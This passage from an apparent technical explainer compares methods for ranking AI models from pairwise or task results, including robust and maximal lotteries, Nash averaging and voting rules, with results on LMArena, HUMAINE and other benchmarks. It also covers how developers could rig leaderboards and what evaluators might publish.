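A robust lottery maximises the score V, which Khalaf and colleagues prove is the only way of scoring lotteries that meets three requirements. When the set contains a single table, the score must match the usual worst-case margin. An evaluator who is unsure which of two sets is right must judge a lottery by the worse of its two scores. The score must also vary continuously with the set.

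The tested version treats the size of each user group as uncertain. The evaluator starts from reference shares, such as those in the data, and chooses a radius ρ between 0 and 1. A population counts as plausible if it can be reached by moving at most a fraction ρ of the total weight between groups. Setting ρ to 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery for the reference population, while setting it to 1 makes any mix plausible, including one with only a single group.

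The worst case has a simple form when ρ is no larger than the smallest group's share. Let f(k, j) be the lottery's expected margin against agent j in group k, and let f̄(j) be the average over groups, weighted by the reference shares. The worst shift takes ρ from the group where the lottery does best against j and gives it to the group where it does worst. The evaluator can therefore find the robust lottery with a linear program that maximises t subject to these conditions:

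- f̄(j) − ρ × (H(j) − L(j)) ≥ t for every agent j
- L(j) ≤ f(k, j) ≤ H(j) for every agent j and group k
- the probabilities in p add up to 1, and none is negative

At the solution, H(j) and L(j) equal the highest and lowest group margins, except where looser values make no difference. Khalaf and colleagues give a longer program that works for any ρ. Its size grows with the number of models times the number of groups, so a standard solver can easily handle 23 models and four groups.

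The last row of this table gives the method's result for the English and Spanish example with ρ = 1. The win rates are against the strongest opponent in each group.

| Lottery | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | English users | Spanish users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal, English share just above half | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| Maximal, English share just below half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 35% | 35% |
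| Robust, ρ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery raises the lowest win rate from 20% or 35% to 40%. But it gives no weight to model 3, the one model that Spanish users prefer to model 1. It gives weight to model 2 instead because both groups prefer model 2 to model 3, so the win rate falls less when the opponent picks model 3. A robust lottery maximises the lowest win rate, so it can leave out a group's favourite.

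A small radius doesn't remove jumps either. With ρ = 0.05 and an English share of 50%, the robust lottery puts 95% on model 1 and 5% on model 2. At an English share of 49%, it puts 47% on model 1, 1% on model 2 and 52% on model 3. The guaranteed margin is about −0.03 in both cases, so the weights can jump while the guarantee stays nearly the same, as with ordinary maximal lotteries. The reference shares stop affecting the result only at ρ = 1.

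Khalaf and colleagues also derive a value of ρ from the sample size. With K groups, n votes and a failure probability δ, it is

ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) × ln(2/δ)), up to a maximum of 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true group shares then lie within the radius, and the robust lottery loses by at most 4ρ in the true population. For the four language groups in the LMArena data and δ = 0.05, ρ is about 0.024. An evaluator who chooses a larger value has to justify it by concern for small groups or for a future change in who uses the models. The theorem is also little reason to prefer a robust lottery to the ordinary maximal lottery, which by the same argument loses by at most 2ρ.

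### Results on LMArena and HUMAINE

Khalaf and colleagues grouped LMArena voters by the language of their prompts, the only information about the voters in the data. English accounted for 26,172 votes, Polish for 4,842, Russian for 3,530 and Chinese for 2,565. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an earlier draft, Khalaf and colleagues report that the robust lottery with no cost limit put 36.3% of its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% on DeepSeek R1, 27.4% on an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% on Opus 4.

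They also measured the reversal rate, which is the probability that two language groups, drawn in proportion to their votes, prefer different models from a given pair. For the five most disputed pairs, it was between 42% and 47%. For example, English users preferred Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Chinese, Polish and Russian users preferred Gemini.

These rates are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem. Each one can be reproduced from the published vote counts as twice the product of the vote shares of the languages on each side, so it cannot exceed 50% and does not depend on how strong each group's preference is. In four of the five pairs, English is on one side and all the other languages are on the other, so the rate mainly reflects the share of votes that were in English. Each group's preference also rests on only 5 to 127 votes. If two models were equally good in every language,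 English would still differ from all three other languages by chance about one time in eight, and these five pairs are the most extreme of 253.

Tests on held-out votes give better evidence. Khalaf and colleagues computed lotteries from 80% of the votes, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this 200 times. As ρ increased, the win rate on held-out votes rose for the worst-served language group and fell slightly for the best-served groups. The gap between training and test win rates for the whole population shrank from about 6% at ρ = 0 to about 2% at ρ = 1. The lottery also went from putting all its weight on one model to spreading it across several, including o3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

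Part of the smaller gap probably comes from averaging out noise. The test set has about 29 votes per pair. If the lottery contains only one model and that model is tested against whichever of its 22 rivals does best, some rivals will seem to beat it by luck. A mixture of several models combines more votes against each opponent, so luck matters less. The test is weakest for the smallest groups, since there are only about two held-out Chinese votes per pair. Repeating the split 200 times reduces the effect of any one split, but it reuses the same votes.

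HUMAINE, a collection of 174,000 votes on 33 models, also records voters' age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. Khalaf and colleagues kept 15 models and grouped voters by ethnicity, then separately by politics (Democrat, Republican, Labour and Independent). The ethnic groups were again uneven, with between 1,392 and 14,266 votes each. For these groups, a larger ρ again raised the win rate of the worst-served on held-out votes and modestly lowered that of the best-served.

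They ran the same analysis on Search Arena, where people compare models that search the web, with groups based on language or on what the user wanted. They also ran it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, with five benchmarks in place of user groups. There, a model beats another on a question if it answers correctly and the other doesn't. This use of robust lotteries checks whether the result survives a change in the mix of tasks, and it draws on far more data, from 19,303 comparisons on CommonsenseQA to 226,540 on MMLU.

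### What robustness costs

Robust lotteries keep some useful properties of maximal lotteries. A model that at least ties with every other model in all the plausible populations can receive all the weight, and must receive it all if it also beats each rival in at least one of those populations. Adding weaker variants of a model, which do no better than the original against any opponent, leaves the weights of the other models unchanged.

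They lose population consistency, however. Khalaf and colleagues prove this with three possible tables, in which each pairing is either a certain win or a tie:

- Table a: model 3 beats model 2, and both beat model 1.
- Table b: model 2 beats model 3, and both beat model 1.
- Table c: model 1 beats model 3, and model 2 ties with both.

Suppose the evaluator has one batch of data that may follow table a, table b or any blend of the two, and a second batch that may follow a, c or any blend of those. An even split between models 2 and 3 is a robust lottery for each batch, with a guaranteed margin of −½. If the evaluator merges the batches in equal parts, that split still guarantees only −½, but putting one third on model 2 and two thirds on model 3 guarantees −⅓. The robust lottery shifts towards model 3 because model 3 does best under table a, which can hold for all the merged data, while tables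 b and c can each hold for only half. In general, the best guarantee after merging is never worse than the average of the two separate ones.

The result also depends on the choice of groups. A group that the evaluator leaves out, or that the data don't identify, gets no direct protection. On LMArena, for example, the method can't protect beginners from a model that suits only experts, because the data don't include users' expertise. At ρ = 1, a group with ten votes per pair counts as much as one with a hundred, so if the evaluator splits users into many small groups, the smallest and noisiest can determine the lottery. Merging small groups or using a smaller ρ limits their influence.

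### Choosing which comparisons to collect

If a check shows that the result is fragile, the evaluator can collect more data. In the running example, another 100 games between A and B would help most, because that pairing determines whether there is a cycle, while the same number between C and A would only refine the weights.

Lanctot and colleagues simulated active evaluation, in which each algorithm can pick the task and the two agents to sample next. They ran the simulation with 50 tasks whose rankings mostly agreed with the true ranking, and again with tasks whose rankings differed more from it. The table shows the average error for the top three agents.

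| Method | Tasks mostly agree | Tasks disagree more |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.049 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 |
| Maximal lotteries, repeated | 0.019 | 0.079 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 |

Greater disagreement between tasks raised the error of every method, which fits the trade-off Zhang and Hardt describe. Nash averaging, which concentrates on the hardest tasks, did worst in both cases.

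Proportional representation, the best method when tasks disagree, is meant to find a smaller set of tasks that represents the different rankings fairly and sample mainly from it, but its best setting kept all 50 tasks. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that its advantage may instead come from averaging each agent's scores on a task before ranking the agents. On Atari, dropping games raised the error from 0.045 with all 57 to 0.075 with about 44 and 0.123 with about 25.

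Most of the other methods picked tasks and agents at random. One exception favoured agents with high or uncertain averages. It matched the plain average in the simulation with similar tasks, where both did best, and on Atari, where both did worst. The study is therefore better evidence about how to combine results than about which ones to collect. Lanctot and colleagues leave it to future work to study methods that target the most uncertain comparisons.

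In the test with eight near-clones, the error also depended on how the equilibrium was computed. Nash averaging had an error of 0.178 when it solved the game afresh from all the data so far, but only 0.019 when two learning algorithms played the game and gradually adjusted their choices. Lanctot and colleagues also found a lower error for the gradual version without clones, and suggest that it may do better because its mixture changes more smoothly. However, the gradual version did badly on Atari.

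### Smoothed equilibria

An evaluator can also use an equilibrium defined so that it changes smoothly with the data. In a logit equilibrium, each agent's probability is proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is its expected payoff against the mixture and τ sets the amount of noise.

With τ = 0.1 and margins as payoffs, the weights in the running example are about 0.18 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.11 for C, whether A beats B 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. C's payoff rating is about −0.14 in both cases, instead of jumping from 0 to −0.4. But the mixture is slightly easier to beat, as it loses to B by about 0.045. The evaluator also has to choose τ, and larger values make the weights more equal.

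Balduzzi and colleagues mention this kind of smoothing as a more stable alternative to Nash equilibrium, but note that it is not clone invariant. If we add an exact copy of C to the example above, each copy gets its own share of the noise. A's weight falls from 0.18 to 0.14, C's total weight rises from 0.11 to 0.14, and C's rating drops from −0.14 to −0.18. Liu and colleagues' affinity entropy corrects for exact copies, but their method removes almost all the noise by the end, so the final equilibrium can still jump. Stopping while some noise remains might give ratings that are steady and clone invariant.

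## Reading, choosing and reporting the result

In the running example, C has the smallest weight but the highest average margin. Anyone used to leaderboards will probably make the mistake of taking a weight of 0.57 to mean a better agent than a weight of 0.14.

### What a weight, a zero and a tie mean

C's share of 0.14 comes from A's narrow lead over B, in games that C did not play. The share is how much of C the mixture needs so that no opponent can beat the mixture.

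Agents with zero weight can differ greatly in strength. Suppose the leader beats the second agent in 51% of games and the third in 95%. Both losers get a weight of 0, but their payoff ratings are −0.02 and −0.90. Readers who see only the weights can't tell that the second agent nearly matched the leader.

Agents that tie for first place in a Nash average each break even against the equilibrium mixture, but they need not be alike or evenly matched. A, B and C all score 0, although C beats A in 90% of games, and the four models that tied on LiveBench each had a different strong task.

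Neither kind of rating predicts the result of a single match, which Elo is designed to do. Putting the Nash averages from the four-agent example into Elo's formula gives an even chance for every pairing of A, B and C, and gives D a 28% chance against each of them. D actually wins 20% of its games against A, 30% against B and 40% against C. If two agents have met often enough, their recorded win rate is a better guide.

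A maximal lottery does guarantee that no opponent gains an advantage over it on average. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), which looks for a separate equilibrium in each context, measures this with exploitability, the largest advantage an opponent can obtain. The same measure works for any mixture of A, B and C:

| Mixture | Exploitability | Best opponent |
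|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.80 | C |
| Always B | 0.20 | A |
| Always C | 0.40 | B |
| One third each | 0.13 | C |
| Maximal lottery | 0 | none |

The paper's other measure, head-to-head game value, is the advantage over one specified opponent. "Always B" has a value of 0.07 against the equal mixture but is more exploitable. A good result against one opponent therefore does not show that a mixture is safe against others.

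### Are equilibrium weights more objective?

Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash averaging "a significant step towards more *objective* evaluation". They argue that people who build benchmarks have to choose which tasks and agents to keep, and can easily favour some agents, deliberately or by accident. If the method ignores redundant entries, evaluators can include everything and have less reason to select. They compare this to physics, where the speed of light is fundamental because it is the same in every inertial frame of reference. Similarly, they argue, adding redundant tasks or agents should not change the result of an evaluation.

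A rating method can be unaffected by copies of agents or tasks and still give incorrect ratings. For example, a method that gave every agent the same rating would be unaffected by copies. Nash averaging replaces weights chosen by a person with weights calculated from the agents and tasks present, but people still choose which models to test, the encoding and the payoffs. On AgentBench, a different set of models could have moved most of the weight away from web shopping.

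The method is objective in the narrower sense that two evaluators with the same table and settings get the same weights, whatever result they hoped for. If their pools of agents differ, they may weight the same tasks very differently.

Weights can be defined without relying on a person or a pool. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as performance across all computable tasks, with each task weighted by its complexity. Balduzzi and colleagues object that nobody can compute this measure and that it may put too much weight on the simplest tasks.

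Lanctot and colleagues want the evaluator to set the weights, because a task's importance depends on context. When they gave toxicity five votes on HELM, the winner changed, and any reader could see the reason and disagree with it. The weight on web shopping, by contrast, isn't based on anyone's view of how much that task matters.

Stated weights are better when the evaluator knows what the agents will be used for and has no stake in the outcome. Equilibrium weights are more useful when readers have reason to distrust whoever would choose the weights, since a developer can try many sets and publish the one that ranks its own model first.

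The robust lotteries of Khalaf and colleagues allow a compromise. The evaluator states reference weights for the tasks and a radius ρ, which limits how far the worst-case weights can depart from them. With ten tasks at 10% each and ρ = 0.1, no task can count for more than 20%, so one unusual task can't dominate the rating the way web shopping nearly did.

### What clone invariance does not cover

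Clone invariance covers exact copies. Khalaf and colleagues extend it to variants that do no better than the original against any opponent, including the original. They describe the extension as strictly stronger than ordinary clone invariance, but it leaves out one case that the ordinary definition covers. If three variants have identical results against outsiders and beat each other in a cycle, none is the strongest, so the extension does not apply.

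Real data will rarely meet the theorem's condition exactly. Suppose a pool of 23 models gains a variant that is truly as good as one of them. Sampling noise will make the variant score above the original against about half of the other 22 models. The chance that it scores no higher against any of them is about one in four million, if the results are independent and there are no exact ties.

The table below shows how different newcomers change the maximal lottery over A, B and C. The mixed variant of C ties with C, loses to B by 0.3 (C loses by 0.4), and beats A by 0.7 (C wins by 0.8). E is a different agent that beats B in 70% of games but loses to A and C in 60%.

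| Newcomer | A | B | C | Newcomer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 | – |
| Exact copy of C | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Variant of C, weaker against everyone | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0 |
| Mixed variant of C | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.167 |
| E | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The mixed variant replaces C and changes the other weights only slightly. Near-clones usually have small effects, but the lottery can change abruptly when a margin is close to zero.

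E has a much larger effect. A leaves the support, although it beats two of its three rivals and its earlier results haven't changed. A's place depended on beating B, and B is less useful in the mixture because it loses to E. A's payoff rating falls from 0 to −0.2. The plain averages still rank C above B and B above A.

C's developer could enter E to raise C's weight from 0.14 to 0.40, and the two entries would then have 80% of the lottery's total weight. E might be a narrow program, trained only to beat B, that nobody would use. An evaluator can check for this by solving the game again with one entry per developer. Here that removes either C or E, and the result shows how much C's weight depended on E.

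### How many tasks it takes to rig a leaderboard

Developers can also rig a leaderboard by training a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) counts how many tasks a developer must include in training to put a given model first. It assumes the model gets a perfect score on those tasks and keeps its old scores on the rest. If each task is treated as a voter, this kind of rigging is a form of bribery studied in voting theory, in which someone pays voters to move one candidate up their ballots.

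The comparison covers four rules. One uses a model's mean score, and another uses its median score. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task, averaged over the tasks. Pairwise majority requires the model to match or beat every rival on at least half of the tasks. The data come from HELM, which has results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has results for 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

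| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is hard to rig because a few perfect scores can't make up for ordinary results elsewhere. Suppose the leader beats 95% of models on every task and the developer's model beats 50%. Training on a task can raise the developer's win rate there by at most 50 percentage points, so closing the gap requires training on about 22 of the 24 tasks. Under pairwise majority, first place on half of the tasks is always enough, and the developer's model in this example would need first place on all 12.

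These figures describe a typical model, which starts far from the top. The ranking of the rules is less clear for models already near the top, which have more to gain from cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on at most five tasks would put 0.49% of models first under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, with overlapping confidence intervals.

A rule that resists this kind of cheating may not resist other kinds. Mean win rate ranks agents the same way as Borda when there are no ties, so adding copies of agents can still distort it. Gordienko and colleagues also made assumptions that favour the developer, because real training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and may lower them on other tasks.

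The analysis does not cover maximal lotteries, Nash averages or deviation ratings, but its results for pairwise majority apply partly to maximal lotteries with tasks as voters. Ignoring tied scores, a model that matches or beats each rival on half of the tasks can receive all the weight, so the task counts for pairwise majority are upper limits on how many tasks a developer needs. Getting only part of the weight may take fewer. Both sets of results have a Condorcet winner before any cheating, so a maximal lottery over the original data would put all its weight on one model.

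Nash averaging can be much easier to rig if a developer only wants a tie for first place. Suppose a strong model gets 50% of the answers right on one task and 90% on nine others, while a weak model gets 30% on all ten. The task player puts all its weight on the first task, and the strong model leads. The published task weights show the weak model's developer which task to train on. If the developer trains the model on that task alone, and it scores 100% there and still 30% on the rest, the task player must spread its weight. Both models then get a Nash average of 0.68, although their plain averages are 0.86 for the strong model and 0.37 for the weak one.

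### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the question the evaluator wants to answer.

| Question | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How well will an agent do on a known mix of tasks? | Average, weighted by that mix | Duplicate tasks count twice |
| Who is likely to win the next match? | Elo or Bradley–Terry | Fails when there are cycles |
| Who is best across tasks with different units? | Voting rule | Ignores the size of each win |
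| Which mixture of agents will no rival beat? | Maximal lottery | Weights are not grades |
| Who holds up if an opponent picks the tasks? | Nash average | A few tasks decide the result |
| Who stands out when prompts or other players also matter? | Deviation rating | Needs a result for every combination |
| Which mixture serves every user group acceptably? | Robust lottery | Depends on the groups and on ρ |

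If there is a Condorcet winner, the choice among ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries affects only the lower places. An average or a Nash average can still give a different winner, because it uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

Elo is best suited to direct contests. Lanctot and colleagues note that it uses only head-to-head results and no information about tasks. If a cycle is large and each pair has played many games, multidimensional Elo predicts results better than Elo does. If most pairs have never played each other, Soft Condorcet Optimization is a safer way to get a full ranking than a maximal lottery.

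A lottery also has a practical advantage for a company that wants to deploy several models. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the linear program can limit cost and response time, or require a minimum score on an outside benchmark. A ranking does not show which combination of models meets these requirements.

*Nash without Numbers* proposes a middle option between raw scores and full rankings. In its Atari experiment, each agent gets one of four grades on each task, based on quartiles, and the method computes an equilibrium from these grades. Tasks no longer need a common scale, and a tiny difference in score matters only at the boundary between two grades. However, quartiles depend on which agents are in the pool, so adding weak agents could raise the grades of the others.

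### What to publish

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), which Lanctot and colleagues cite, Burnell and colleagues recommend that evaluators explain clearly how they combine results. For an equilibrium method, a full report would include:

- the payoff matrix, with the number of games or votes behind each entry
- the encoding, including the treatment of ties and missing pairs and any rescaling
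- the rule for choosing among several equilibria
- the support, with the weight and the payoff rating of every agent
- the weights on tasks or prompts, if the game has them
- the range of each weight and rating when the evaluator resamples the data
- the result without each agent in the support, and with one entry per developer
- the plain average beside the equilibrium ratings.

For the running example, the main table would be short:

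| | Average margin | Weight | Payoff rating | Weight without A | Weight without B | Weight without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.29 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

With 100 games per pair, all three agents have positive weight in 97% of resamples, and 95% of C's resampled weights lie between 0 and about 0.25. A note below the table would give these figures. A reader can then see that the average and the lottery disagree, that the result depends on all three agents, and that C's exact weight is too uncertain to mean much.

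When a game has several equilibria, the rule for choosing one matters because software may return any of them. The maximal-lottery function in pref_voting, a Python library of voting methods, picks one at random, so two people could publish different weights from the same data. The function also lets the user transform the margins first, so the report should state the encoding.

Evaluators also need a threshold for ties, since a solver's rounding error can give tied agents slightly different ratings. Liu and colleagues treat ratings within 0.0001 of each other as equal and list those models alphabetically.

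If there is more than one reasonable way to run the tests, the evaluator can solve the game for each. Lanctot and colleagues did this with their voting rules on Atari. Atari games are deterministic, so testers vary the start, either by making the agent wait or by beginning with a human player's moves. All nine voting rules gave the same rankings under both protocols.

### Software and adoption

Evaluators can use existing code for these methods in the OpenSpiel library, whose *Available algorithms* lists α-Rank, Nash averaging and voting-as-evaluation. Lanctot and colleagues put their code for the voting rules there, with example applications and datasets. Work on the library's documentation has continued, and *open_spiel Documentation* is dated 22 May 2026.

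Some public leaderboards already use voting rules. According to Gordienko and colleagues, MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numerical representations, uses Borda. HELM at first used mean win rate because its tests reported different metrics that were hard to average. In 2025 its HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, because mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison and is sensitive to small differences in score. Maximal lotteries can have both problems when there is no Condorcet winner. Researchers obtained the equilibrium results for AgentBench, LiveBench and LMArena by reanalysing the data, and the leaderboards did not publish them as their own rankings.
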